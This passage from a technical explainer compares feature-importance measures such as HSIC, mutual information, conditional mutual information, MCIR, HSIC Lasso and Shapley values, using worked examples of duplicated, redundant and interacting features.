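On real data, each duplicate gets full credit however many there are. With independent masks, each duplicate gets less credit as their number grows. Suppose a photograph shows $k$ identical cats, each in its own patch, and the model returns 1 if at least one cat is visible and 0 otherwise. The following derivation uses only the definitions and does not come from Novello and colleagues.

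When cat $i$ is visible, the output is always 1, so $\mathbb{E}[M_iQ] = \tfrac12$. The output is 0 only if all $k$ masks hide their cats, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The covariance is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(M_i, Q) = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\big(1 - 2^{-k}\big) = 2^{-(k+1)}.$$

For the MI, let $h(p)$ be the entropy in bits of a yes/no variable with probability $p$. Seeing cat $i$ settles the output. Not seeing it leaves the output at 0 with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. So

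$$I(M_i;Q) = h\big(2^{-k}\big) - \tfrac12\, h\big(2^{-(k-1)}\big).$$

| Identical cats | Covariance of each | HSIC of each | MI of each (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.138 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 0.004 | 0.066 |

The HSIC column uses kernels that depend only on whether two values are equal. Each added cat halves the covariance and divides HSIC by four. With four cats, the heat map is nearly blank even though the model responds only to cats.

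Redundancy shrinks all the cats' scores together, which might not matter to the analyst if the picture contained only cats, but it can rank each cat below a feature that affects the output less than the cats do together. Suppose two cats and a food bowl are each visible half the time, independently of one another, and the model adds 1 to its class score when at least one cat is visible and 0.6 when the bowl is visible. The bowl ranks first with linear-kernel HSIC, because its covariance with the output is 0.15 and each cat's is 0.125. It also ranks first by MI, with 1 bit against 0.311 for each cat. Yet hiding both cats lowers the class score by 1, while hiding the bowl lowers it by only 0.6.

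The scores also don't show whether the model needs both cats or just one. For a model that returns 1 only when both cats are visible, each patch again has a covariance of 0.125 and an MI of 0.311 bits. The scores match because swapping "visible" with "hidden" and 1 with 0 turns one model into the other, and with fair masks this swap leaves the scores unchanged. With the same equality kernel for the output, the interaction score is also the same for both models, at 0.031, because HSIC squares the interaction and so loses its sign. An analyst can distinguish the models by blacking out one cat in the original photograph. The output stays at 1 if either cat suffices and falls to 0 if the model needs both.

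*Less is More* (2025) handles redundant regions with a greedy search that scores each region given those already chosen and adds a small bonus for regions that differ from them. With two interchangeable cats, a purely greedy search would credit the first cat it selects with the whole increase in the model's score and the second with none. This avoids the shrinkage, but which cat gets the credit then depends on the order of selection.

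### The cost of unrealistic inputs

Random masks show how the model behaves on damaged images. If each of 49 patches is blacked out with probability one half, the average image is about half black, and only about one mask in 200,000 leaves 40 or more patches visible. A classifier trained on intact photographs may respond differently to images with so much missing, or may react to the black squares themselves. A high HSIC score then describes a real effect on the masked images, but that effect may be absent from the original image.

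Leaving more patches visible makes the images more natural, but the score then handles duplicates worse. If each patch stays visible with probability $p$, the covariance for one of $k$ interchangeable cats is $p(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.5$, adding a second cat halves the covariance. With $p = 0.9$, the covariance falls to a tenth, from 0.09 to 0.009, because the masks seldom hide both cats at once. The simple kernel that separates interactions also depends on $p = 0.5$.

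For tabular data, *GRANITE* (2026) offers a partial remedy by dividing the input space into regions where explanations that preserve correlations agree with explanations that ignore them. In one data set, the two kinds of explanation gave very different effects of temperature and humidity at low and high values, but they matched closely after GRANITE split the data by hour and temperature. This works when most of the correlation comes from differences between regions. It cannot help with exact duplicates, such as temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, because each still determines the other within any region where temperature varies.

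### Used features that score zero

Correlation can also hide a feature that the model uses. The earlier heat-loss model returned the difference between two temperatures with a correlation of 0.9. Suppose it instead returns $Q = X_1 - 0.9X_2$. The covariance of $X_2$ with the output is $0.9 - 0.9 = 0$, and if the temperatures are jointly Gaussian, $X_2$ and $Q$ are independent. Every marginal dependence measure then gives $X_2$ a score of zero, although its coefficient is almost as large in magnitude as that of $X_1$. Sampling the temperatures independently raises the MI between $X_2$ and $Q$ from zero to 0.30 nats.

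Sampling the inputs independently does not help with the staircase light, because its two switches are already independent. Each switch scores zero although the model needs both. Novello and colleagues give an example of this problem with three inputs, each ranging from 0 to 2. The output is 1 if $x_1$ is below 1 and exactly one of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is above 1, and 0 otherwise. When the inputs are sampled independently and uniformly, the output is 1 with probability 1/4 whatever the value of $x_2$, and the same holds for $x_3$. Both inputs therefore have an HSIC of zero, although the output depends on them whenever $x_1$ is below 1.

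Scoring pairs can find such inputs, but only with a suitable kernel. With Gaussian kernels and 10,000 samples, the HSIC was 0.003 for the pair $(x_2, x_3)$ and 0.014 for $(x_1, x_2)$, which scored higher because $x_1$ has a strong effect of its own. Subtracting the individual scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ from their joint HSIC gave $-0.004$, which makes no sense as an interaction strength. With a kernel that separates the effects, the interaction was close to zero for $(x_1, x_2)$ and clearly larger for $(x_2, x_3)$.

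Pair scores can likewise miss interactions among three or more features. If a lamp has three switches and flipping any one of them reverses it, the positions of any two switches are independent of whether the lamp is on, and only all three together determine it. A grid of 49 patches has 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples, so checking larger groups soon becomes impractical. A total index avoids this search by including in each patch's score all the interactions it takes part in. Novello and colleagues report that total HSIC indices are possible with their kernel but brought no significant advantage on images.

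A feature the model uses scores exactly zero only when the probabilities balance precisely. If each of the two staircase switches is up 60% of the time, independently of the other, a single switch has an MI of only 0.028 bits with the lamp, but provides 0.97 bits once the other switch is known. An estimate from a few hundred rows could easily miss the 0.028 bits, so near-zero scores are a practical problem even where exact zeros are rare. The fair masks used in the HSIC attribution method do create the exact balance.

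### When the highest-scoring set leaves out a needed feature

Scoring whole sets of features doesn't reliably catch combinations, because the set with the highest HSIC can leave out an informative feature. In the earlier example from Liu and Ruan, one feature agrees with the output 90% of the time and a weaker one agrees 80% of the time. The strong feature alone has a higher HSIC (0.120) than both together (0.106) or the weaker one alone (0.067), so the search keeps only the strong feature. But the weaker feature adds information about the output. The strong feature alone predicts the output with 90% confidence, which rises to 97% if the weaker feature agrees with it and drops to 69% if the weaker feature disagrees. The output in this example is not a deterministic function of the two features, so it represents a true label or the output of a model with further inputs.

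The weaker feature's own score is well above zero, so a ranking of single features would not have hidden it. The loss comes from the way HSIC compares sets. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be twice the agreement rates minus 1, here 0.8 and 0.6. For the Gaussian kernel of width 1, the search drops the weaker feature whenever

$$\frac{\Delta_1^2 - \Delta_2^2}{\Delta_1^2 + \Delta_2^2} > e^{-2} \approx 0.135.$$

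In the example the left side is 0.28, so the search would keep the weaker feature alongside the strong one only if the weaker one agreed with the output about 85% of the time. A kernel of width 2 raises the left side to 0.61, and the search then keeps both features, but it would still drop a feature that agreed with the output only 65% of the time. Changing the kernel cannot solve the problem in general, because Liu and Ruan's proof gives such a counterexample for every Gaussian or Laplace kernel and many others.

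Giving each feature a continuous weight, instead of keeping or dropping it, does not help either. Liu and Ruan also study a search that multiplies each feature by an adjustable weight and limits the overall size of the weights. In their counterexample, the best weight for the weaker feature is exactly zero. With characteristic kernels, the search guarantees that the chosen features depend on the output whenever the full set does, but not that they contain all the information the full set provides.

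Maximising MI would not drop the weaker feature, since adding a feature never lowers a set's MI. But it also favours including any feature that adds even a trace of information, so the analyst has to limit the size of the set. Liu and Ruan contrast HSIC maximisation with methods that minimise the dependence remaining between the output and all the features once the chosen ones are known. If that dependence reaches zero, the chosen set contains all the information the features hold about the output. These methods need more computation because they require inverting kernel matrices.

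## What changes when a score takes the other features as known?

A conditional score measures only the information a feature adds to those already known. A redundant feature therefore scores zero, and a feature that is informative only in combination with others can score high. However, the score depends on which other features the analyst includes. Exact duplicates both score zero when each is scored with the other known, even if the information they share is important. Conditional scores also take far more data to estimate.

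### Conditional mutual information and the chain rule

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the average reduction in uncertainty about the output from learning $X_j$ when the features in a set $S$ are already known:

$$I(Q;X_j\mid X_S) = H(Q\mid X_S) - H(Q\mid X_S, X_j).$$

An analyst can compute conditional mutual information (CMI) for discrete features by grouping the rows that agree on every feature in $S$, computing the MI between $X_j$ and $Q$ within each group, and averaging the results weighted by group size. CMI is zero exactly when $Q$ is independent of $X_j$ given $X_S$.

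The chain rule splits the information in a set of features into successive contributions:

$$I(Q;X_S,X_j) = I(Q;X_S) + I(Q;X_j\mid X_S).$$

CMI is therefore the MI of the larger set minus the MI of the smaller one. Applied to the earlier coin-flip examples, this subtraction gives:

| Case | Each feature alone (bits) | Each feature given the other (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 0 |
| Separate parts | 1 | 1 |
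| Separate parts plus a shared flag that the model ignores | 1 | 1 |
| Synergy | 1 | 2 |
| Staircase light | 0 | 1 |

The first four cases have identical marginal scores. CMI separates the copies from the rest, including the shared-flag case, which a table of dependence between features could not distinguish from copies. CMI is also a full bit for each switch of the staircase light. But in the synergy case, CMI is a single total of 2 bits, which doesn't show that one bit comes from the feature's own part of the output and the other from the combination.

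In the Gaussian example, $X_1$ is an accurate thermometer, $X_2$ a cheap one that the model ignores, and $X_3$ is wind. The scores in nats are:

| Feature | Alone | Given one other feature | Given both others |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 0.549 | 0.161 (given $X_2$) | 0.283 |
| $X_2$ | 0.388 | 0 (given $X_1$) | 0 |
| $X_3$ | 0.091 | 0.347 (given $X_1$) | 0.347 |

The redundant proxy's score drops from second highest to zero. Wind's score rises because temperature no longer obscures its effect. Wind accounts for a sixth of the output's variance overall, but for half of the variance that remains once $X_1$ is known.

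When each feature is scored given both others, wind ranks above the accurate thermometer, $X_1$, even though temperature contributes four times as much as wind to the output's variance. This happens because the cheap thermometer already provides much of the same information as $X_1$. Without the cheap thermometer, $X_1$ would score 0.805 nats given wind. Wind moves ahead of $X_1$ once the correlation between the thermometers exceeds about 0.87.

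These scores are finite only because the example includes a noise term. If a deterministic model has a continuous output, a continuous feature that moves the output smoothly has infinite CMI given all the others. A yes/no feature has finite CMI, but the amount may not reflect the size of its effect. If a weekend flag changes the forecast by one watt, anyone who knows the other features exactly can work out the flag from the forecast. Its CMI therefore equals all the uncertainty that the other features leave about the flag, just as it would if the flag doubled the forecast.

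### Duplicates cancel each other out

Suppose the model adds temperature and wind, and the table lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Each temperature column scores zero given all the other columns. A reader who concludes from these zeros that temperature is unimportant and deletes both columns loses half the variance of the forecast.

The zero scores for Celsius and Fahrenheit are each correct, because the analyst can remove either column without losing information. But they do not justify removing both. After deleting Fahrenheit, the analyst has to recompute the scores, and Celsius then recovers its full value. Alternatively, the analyst can use the chain rule to put the features in order and credit each with the information it adds to those before it. The credits add up to the information in the whole set, but whichever temperature column comes first gets all the credit for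 temperature.

Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, separate a feature's contribution from its redundancy. They consider how much a feature improves prediction when it joins each possible set of other features, and take the smallest improvement as its score. In one of their examples, each variable in a chain equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1:

$$X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y.$$

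If the improvement is the reduction in squared error, $X_1$ contributes 1 when no other feature is known, and 0 once $X_2$ or $X_3$ is known. $X_2$ contributes 2 alone, 1 given $X_1$, and 0 given $X_3$. $X_3$ contributes 3 alone and 1 given $X_2$. Their Shapley values are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83, so both redundant features keep a positive score. The smallest improvements they make, whichever other features are known, are 0, 0 and 1, so only $X_3$ has a positive score under that measure.

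MCI, the score that Catav and colleagues derived from their axioms, uses the largest improvement instead and would give 1, 2 and 3. Duplicated features get full credit under the maximum and zero under the minimum.

Taking the minimum identifies redundancy only if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, an assumption Zheng and Raskutti call null monotonicity. The staircase light violates it, because each switch's smallest improvement is zero although neither switch is redundant. Zheng and Raskutti derive null monotonicity from a standard assumption about causal graphs that rules out such exact cancellations.

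### Why conditional dependence is harder to estimate

CMI requires comparisons between rows that agree on the known features, and each added feature leaves fewer such rows. Take 5,000 rows, ten equally filled bins for every variable, and a candidate feature that is pure noise. If all the features are independent, the average binned estimates are:

| Features already known | Groups of rows | Rows per group | Estimated information in pure noise (bits) |
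|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 500 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Uneven counts inflate the estimate in each group, so the error at first grows with the number of groups. With five known features, about 95% of the rows are alone in their group. A single row cannot show dependence, so the estimate is close to zero even for a feature that matters.

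Nearest-neighbour methods avoid fixed bins but still require rows that are close together in every known feature. As the number of features grows, even the nearest rows differ noticeably. In a stress test by Sengupta and colleagues, about 10% to 56% of nearest-neighbour estimates were negative, although the true quantities cannot be. The Gaussian copula method works better with many features because it uses only their correlations, but it still misses U-shaped dependence.

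Testing whether CMI is zero is even harder. The permutation test for ordinary independence shuffles the outputs among all rows. A conditional version would have to shuffle only among rows with the same values of the known features, but continuous values almost never repeat.

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves that no test design can remove this difficulty. If a test of conditional independence for continuous variables has a false-alarm rate of at most, say, 5% for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, then it detects any real conditional dependence at most 5% of the time, however large the sample. This is no better than ignoring the data and raising an alarm at random in 5% of cases.

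A continuous known feature can contain information about another feature in its distant decimal places. Suppose the output depends on wind speed even when temperature is known. A second distribution can look almost identical to this one, except that the far decimals of the temperature encode the wind speed. In the second distribution, wind speed adds no information about the output once temperature is known. No finite sample reliably distinguishes the two distributions, so a test that avoids false alarms in the second cannot detect the dependence in the first.

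Useful tests therefore need assumptions, for example that the output varies smoothly with the known features. Shah and Peters propose a test that predicts both the feature and the output from the known features, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. It controls false alarms if the predictions are accurate enough, but it can miss dependence that leaves the errors uncorrelated.

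### MCIR: conditioning on a few related features

Sengupta and colleagues compute MCIR by conditioning each feature on a small neighbourhood of related features instead of all the others, which limits the estimation problem.

1. For each feature, list the others that depend on it most. Their standard screening keeps features with an absolute correlation of at least 0.60, up to a maximum of six.
2. Choose one neighbourhood size $r$ for all features, and let $\Phi(i)$ be the first $r$ features on the list for $X_i$.
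3. Estimate the information that the feature adds to its neighbours, $U_i = I(Q;X_i\mid X_{\Phi(i)})$, and the information that they all carry together, $J_i = I(Q;X_i,X_{\Phi(i)})$.
4. Compute the score

$$C_i = \frac{2U_i}{U_i+J_i},$$

and set it to zero if both quantities are zero.

The second step minimises

$$V(r) + \lambda_B B(r) + \lambda_D\,\frac{r}{r_{\max}}.$$

$V(r)$ measures how much the feature rankings disagree when the procedure is repeated on resampled data. $B(r)$ measures how strongly features still depend on candidates outside their neighbourhoods, and the last term discourages large neighbourhoods. The default weights are $\lambda_B = 1$ and $\lambda_D = 0.10$. In the test of these weights, the rule always chose one neighbour. One neighbour is enough to detect a near-copy, but not a column that is redundant only given two others, such as a total next to its two parts.

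Let $H_i = I(Q;X_{\Phi(i)})$ be the information the neighbours alone carry about the output. By the chain rule, $J_i = H_i + U_i$, so the score equals $2U_i/(2U_i+H_i)$ and always lies between 0 and 1. It is 0 exactly when the feature adds no information beyond its neighbours, as when it is fully redundant with them. It is 1 when the feature adds some information and the neighbours alone carry none. Like MI, the score does not change under invertible transformations of the variables.

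The ratio rises whenever the simpler share $U_i/J_i$ rises, so the factor of 2 and the sum in the denominator change the scores but not the ranking. If each feature in the coin-flip cases has the other as its neighbour, MCIR is 0 for copies, 0.67 for separate parts and 0.80 for synergy.

### A score for uniqueness, not strength

The Gaussian example shows what the ratio leaves out. With the standard threshold, the two thermometers are each other's neighbours and wind has none:

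| Feature | Neighbour | $U$ (nats) | $J$ (nats) | MCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (accurate thermometer) | $X_2$ | 0.161 | 0.549 | 0.45 |
| $X_2$ (cheap thermometer) | $X_1$ | 0 | 0.549 | 0 |
| $X_3$ (wind) | None | 0.091 | 0.091 | 1 |

The redundant proxy correctly scores 0. Wind gets the highest possible score because, without neighbours, $U$ and $J$ are the same quantity and the ratio is 1 for any positive amount of information. If we reduce wind's coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05, it explains only 0.2% of the output's variance but still scores 1. If the screening had then given it $X_1$ as a neighbour, it would score 0.012.

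Sengupta and colleagues point out this property and exclude empty neighbourhoods from their claims about rankings, but requiring at least one neighbour does not solve the problem. If wind's neighbour is an air-pressure reading that is independent of the output, then $H_i = 0$ and wind again scores 1. A feature's score depends partly on how informative its neighbours are, so a strong feature with a strong neighbour can rank below a weak feature with an uninformative one. An analyst can check for this by printing $U$ next to the ratio.

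The score can miss a redundant feature when its correlation with another falls just below the screening threshold. If the thermometers have a correlation of 0.60, the cheap one has a neighbour and scores 0. At 0.59, neither has a neighbour and both score 1, although the cheap one is still redundant. Pairwise screening also fails for the staircase light. Its two switches are independent, so neither becomes the other's neighbour and both score 0. If the analyst pairs them by hand, both score 1. Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise screening can miss dependence that appears only in combinations.

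The ratio is also unstable for features with little information. If the estimates of $U$ and $J$ are each off by at most $\delta$, and $\delta$ is no more than a quarter of $U+J$, the estimated score is off by at most $8\delta/(U+J)$. For $X_1$ in the table, an error of 0.01 nats can change the score by up to 0.11. For a column of pure noise, $U+J$ is zero, so the bound does not apply. If that column has no neighbours, any positive estimate gives it a score of 1 instead of 0.

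If two features are exact duplicates and each is in the other's neighbourhood, both score 0. Sengupta and colleagues mention a one-sided neighbourhood rule as one remedy. If only the copy has the original as a neighbour, the copy scores 0 and the original is scored as if it had no duplicate.

The definition also assumes that $J_i$ is finite. This excludes any feature that, together with its neighbours, determines a continuous output. For a model that adds temperature and wind, with each as the other's neighbour, $J_i$ is infinite and the ratio is undefined. If we add noise whose standard deviation is a tenth of the output's, each feature scores 0.92. At a hundredth, each scores 0.96, and the scores approach 1 as the noise shrinks further. The assumption holds for tree models, whose outputs are discrete.

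### The total HSIC index

Larsen and Alexanderian use HSIC to measure what is lost when the analyst leaves one input out. If $X_{\sim i}$ denotes all inputs except $X_i$, their first-order and total indices are

$$F_i = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_i,Q)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Q)}, \qquad T_i = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(X_{\sim i},Q)}{\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Q)}.$$

The total index makes sense only if HSIC cannot fall when an input is added to the set. With ordinary Gaussian kernels it can fall. In the earlier example from Liu and Ruan, adding the weaker feature lowered HSIC from 0.120 to 0.106. That feature's total index would then be $T_i = 1 - 0.120/0.106 = -0.13$, even though it adds information.

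The cause is that a Gaussian kernel's function space does not contain constant functions. To use $X_1$ while ignoring $X_2$, the joint space needs functions of the form $f(X_1)\cdot 1$. Larsen and Alexanderian therefore centre each kernel and add 1:

$$k^*(x,x') = 1 + k_c(x,x'),$$
$$k_c(x,x') = k(x,x') - \mathbb{E}[k(x,X_i)] - \mathbb{E}[k(x',X_i)] + \mathbb{E}[k(X_i,X_i')],$$

where $X_i'$ is an independent copy of $X_i$. They call this an augmented kernel and use the product of such kernels for a set of inputs. The product expands in the same way as the patch kernels of Novello and colleagues, into a constant, a term $k_{c,i}$ for each input, and products of these terms. Each term after the constant contributes a nonnegative amount to HSIC, so adding an input can only add to the total. Both indices therefore lie between 0 and 1, even when the inputs are correlated, though the terms then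 no longer separate individual effects from interactions.

The expansion also shows that the total index does not detect redundancy. Leaving out $X_i$ removes every term that contains $k_{c,i}$, including the one that gives the marginal HSIC of $X_i$. Therefore $T_i \ge F_i$, so any input with a nonzero marginal score has a nonzero total index, even if it is completely redundant.

When the only inputs are two exact duplicates with the same kernel, the product is $(1+k_c)^2 = 1 + 2k_c + k_c^2$. Removing one leaves $1+k_c$ and loses at least half of the HSIC, so each duplicate has a total index of at least 0.5 if the output depends on them at all. The index is exactly 0.5 for copies of a fair bit. It is almost the same, 0.51, for two independent bits that supply separate parts of the output, using Gaussian base kernels of width 1. CMI is 0 bits for each copy and 1 bit for each independent bit.

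The earlier model $Q = B_1 + B_2$, with an extra copy of $B_1$ in the table, combines both situations:

| Column | CMI given all other columns (bits) | Total HSIC index |
|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 0 | 0.36 |
| Copy of $B_1$ | 0 | 0.36 |
| $B_2$ | 1 | 0.41 |

The total index ranks $B_2$ first, but only by a small margin, and it would not lead an analyst to delete either copy. It is more useful for detecting synergy, because each switch of the staircase light has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1.

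### The experiments with correlated inputs

Larsen and Alexanderian tested the indices on a model of an investment portfolio,

$$Q = 20X_1 + 16X_2 + 12X_3 + 10X_4 + 4X_5,$$

with normally distributed inputs of variance 1. They increased the correlations in 20 equal steps from zero to their maximum, using 2,000 samples each time. At the maximum, $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_5$ and 0.5 with both $X_2$ and $X_3$, $X_3$ has a correlation of 0.3 with $X_5$, and $X_4$ is independent of the rest.

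$X_1$ had the highest total HSIC index throughout. As the correlations grew, $X_5$ rose from last place to above $X_3$ and $X_4$. The total Sobol' index measures the share of the output's variance that remains when all the other inputs are known, so it is a variance-based analogue of CMI. It fell for every correlated input until the independent $X_4$ appeared dominant.

The model's formula gives exact values that explain the disagreement. At maximum correlation they are:

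| Input | Variance explained by the input alone | Variance left when all other inputs are known |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | 85% | 0.9% |
| $X_2$ | 41% | 2.0% |
| $X_3$ | 33% | 2.6% |
| $X_4$ | 6% | 6.1% |
| $X_5$ | 34% | 0.06% |

$X_5$ ranks above $X_3$ and $X_4$ in the first column, as it does under the total HSIC index. Larsen and Alexanderian also report that Da Veiga's normalised index, which is marginal, gave the same ranking. So in this experiment the total index changed the size of the scores but not their order.

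To decide which ranking was right, they fixed one input at its mean and compared the resulting output distribution with the original, using 10 million samples. At maximum correlation, fixing $X_4$ barely changed the distribution, but fixing $X_5$ changed it considerably. They concluded that the total HSIC index is better than the Sobol' index for simplifying models.

That conclusion depends on how we remove an input. The paper describes the comparison as one with a conditional distribution. Conditioning on $X_5$ at its mean also restricts the inputs correlated with it, and lowers the output's variance by 34%, which is the marginal score of $X_5$ in the table. If we set $X_5$ to its mean in the formula and let the other inputs vary as before, the variance falls by 11%. If we replace $X_5$ with its best prediction from the other inputs, the variance falls by only 0.06%. The test supports the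 total HSIC index for the first two kinds of removal, because both lower the variance by more for $X_5$ than the 6% for $X_4$. It does not show that the Sobol' index is wrong about redundancy.

A second experiment used a model of a cholera epidemic, whose output is the number of infected people over 300 weeks. Some of the estimated correlations between its parameters were extreme, and the one between a bacterial concentration constant and the rate of water contamination rounded to −1.00. With 1,500 samples, the total HSIC index identified the rate of drinking highly infectious water as influential, whether the parameters were independent or correlated. The human birth and death rate scored low in both cases, and fixing it introduced negligible error. Most other scores changed considerably between the two cases. Larsen and Alexanderian do not examine whether the almost perfectly correlated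 pair is redundant.

### Kernel measures that do test conditional dependence

Other kernel measures do reach zero for a redundant feature. In *Kernel Measures of Conditional Dependence* (2007), Fukumizu, Gretton and colleagues subtract the part of the cross-covariance operator that the known features explain and measure what remains. In *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient* (2022), Huang, Deb and Sen compare the output's distribution before and after learning a feature, with the other features known both times. Their coefficient is 0 when the feature adds no information about the output and 1 when it removes all remaining uncertainty.

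For a deterministic model, this coefficient has the same weakness as MCIR. Once all the other features are known, adding the remaining one determines the output, so every feature that is not redundant scores 1, however small its effect.

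## Can shared information be divided among features or measured directly?

Marginal scores count shared information once for every feature that carries it. Conditional scores can omit it, as when two duplicate features each score zero. Some methods avoid both extremes by subtracting a penalty for overlap, dividing the shared information among the features that carry it, or reporting it separately.

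### Subtracting a penalty for overlap

Peng, Long and Ding (2005), in *Feature selection based on mutual information criteria of max-dependency, max-relevance, and min-redundancy*, wanted the set of features that depends most strongly on the class label. Estimating the MI of a large set is difficult, so they derived a criterion that needs only pairs of variables, called minimal-redundancy-maximal-relevance (mRMR). The analyst first picks the feature with the highest MI, and then repeatedly adds the feature with the highest value of

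$$I(X_j;Y) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} I(X_j;X_i),$$

where $S$ is the set of features already chosen. To explain a model, the analyst replaces $Y$ with the output $Q$. The rule resembles Battiti's, but it subtracts the average overlap where he subtracted a weighted sum.

In the earlier Gaussian example, the accurate thermometer $X_1$ comes first. The cheap thermometer $X_2$ then scores $0.388 - 0.830 = -0.442$ nats and wind ($X_3$) scores $0.091 - 0 = 0.091$ nats, so wind comes second. The marginal scores wrongly put the cheap thermometer ahead of wind. A feature that is redundant given $X_1$ cannot score above zero at this step, because the data processing inequality implies $I(X_j;Q) \le I(X_j;X_1)$.

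Averaging weakens the penalty for a copy as the list of chosen features grows. Suppose one feature is a fair bit that has 1 bit of MI with the output, and the table also contains a copy of it. If the original is the only feature chosen so far, the copy scores 0. If the original is one of four chosen features that are independent of each other, the copy scores $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ bits and beats a feature that is unrelated to those four and would add half a bit. mRMR values are also poor measures of importance, because a column of pure noise scores 0, which is higher than the cheap thermometer's score.

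HSIC Lasso makes a similar trade-off for all features at once. Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2012), in *High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso*, start from the centred similarity matrices used to compute HSIC, $\bar K^{(k)}$ for feature $k$ and $\bar L$ for the output. They look for nonnegative weights $\alpha_k$ such that the weighted sum of the feature matrices comes close to the output matrix:

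$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\Big\|\bar L - \sum_k \alpha_k \bar K^{(k)}\Big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k \alpha_k.$$

The setting $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours small weights. Multiplying out the square gives

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{HSIC}(Q,Q) - \sum_k \alpha_k\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X_k,Q) + \tfrac12\sum_{k,l}\alpha_k\alpha_l\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X_k,X_l),$$

where HSIC stands for the trace without its usual divisor. The first term is constant, the second rewards relevance and the third penalises overlap, as in mRMR. An earlier method used MI in place of HSIC, but its objective could then have several local minima. The HSIC version is convex, so a program can find the best weights reliably.

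The thermometer example is easy to solve with linear kernels, normalised so that each HSIC is a squared correlation. The accurate thermometer has relevance 0.667, the cheap one 0.540 and wind 0.167, and the two thermometers overlap by 0.81. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the best weights are 0.617 for the accurate thermometer, 0 for the cheap one and 0.117 for wind. *Ultra High-Dimensional Nonlinear Feature Selection for Big Biological Data* (2016) gives a selection score that explains why the cheap thermometer gets no weight. The score starts with a feature's relevance and, for each feature already chosen, subtracts the overlap between the two multiplied by the chosen feature's weight. The cheap thermometer's score is $0.540 - 0.81 \times 0.617 = 0.04$, which is below $\lambda$, so it is not selected.

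When features are exact copies, the objective depends only on the sum of their weights. Every way of splitting that sum is equally good, so the software's tie-breaking rule decides which copy is selected. With near-copies, the weight tends to go to the one that matches the output slightly better. The choice doesn't show which column the model uses in either case.

*GraphLIME* (Huang, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) uses HSIC Lasso to explain graph neural networks, which classify items partly from their links to other items. For example, it can explain the predicted topic of one scientific paper in a citation network.

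1. Collect the papers within two citation links of it.
2. Record which words each paper contains and the probability that the network gives to the topic.
3. Fit HSIC Lasso with the words as features and the probabilities as the output.
4. Report the words with the largest weights.

This explanation is local, but running the same fit on a whole data set would give a global one.

In one test, Huang and colleagues labelled a random 30% of features untrustworthy and checked whether explanations revealed which predictions depended on them. On a network of 2,708 papers, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 95% for GraphLIME, 89% for LIME, which fits a linear model, and 78% for GNNExplainer, which uses MI. The comparison with GNNExplainer is uneven because a single untrustworthy feature in its explanation was enough to reject a prediction, while the other two methods rejected one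 only if removing such features changed an approximate model's prediction. In another test, the researchers added ten noise features, and GraphLIME rarely selected any of them. They didn't add duplicate features in either test, so the results are better evidence about irrelevant features than about redundant ones.

Like Battiti's rule, mRMR and HSIC Lasso penalise overlap even when it is unrelated to the output. In the earlier case, each of two features carries a different half of the output and a flag that the model ignores. If the features share one flag instead of having separate ones, the second feature's mRMR score falls from 1 bit to 0, the score of a copy. With normalised HSIC and equality kernels, sharing the flag lowers both HSIC Lasso weights by a quarter. Peng and colleagues describe mRMR as equivalent to their original goal, but the two differ here because the second feature adds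 a full bit to the set's MI.

### Dividing the information with Shapley values

Shapley values can divide the information that all the features together provide about the output. Let $v(S) = I(X_S;Q)$ be the payoff of a set $S$. A feature's Shapley value is then its average increase in $v$ over all orders, and by the chain rule every increase is a CMI. With two features, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the marginal and the conditional score:

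$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\, I(X_1;Q) + \tfrac12\, I(X_1;Q\mid X_2).$$

In the coin-flip cases, which marginal MI could not distinguish, the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$ bits for copies, $(1, 1)$ for separate parts and $(1.5, 1.5)$ for synergy. But the two switches of the staircase light also get $(0.5, 0.5)$, like the copies. Deleting either copy loses no information, while deleting either switch loses all of it, so the Shapley values alone do not identify redundancy.

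The Gaussian example shows how the division changes a ranking. All scores are in nats:

| Feature | Alone | Given both others | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ (accurate thermometer) | 0.549 | 0.283 | 0.438 |
| $X_2$ (cheap thermometer) | 0.388 | 0 | 0.216 |
| $X_3$ (wind) | 0.091 | 0.347 | 0.241 |

The accurate thermometer stays first, and wind moves just ahead of the cheap thermometer. The three values add up to 0.896 nats, the information in the whole set. The cheap thermometer still gets about a quarter of this total, although the model does not use its reading, which adds no information beyond $X_1$.

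When a feature has $k$ identical columns, counting the original, only the first to appear in an order raises the payoff. Each column is equally likely to come first, so each gets $1/k$ of the credit. Suppose the output records whether a day is cold (true of 50% of days) and whether it is a public holiday (true of 5%), and the two are independent. The cold-day flag is worth 1 bit and the holiday flag 0.286 bits. Two identical cold-day columns score 0.5 bits each and still rank above the holiday flag, but four score 0.25 bits each and rank below it. Adding the four scores recovers the full bit, but the analyst has to know which columns to add.

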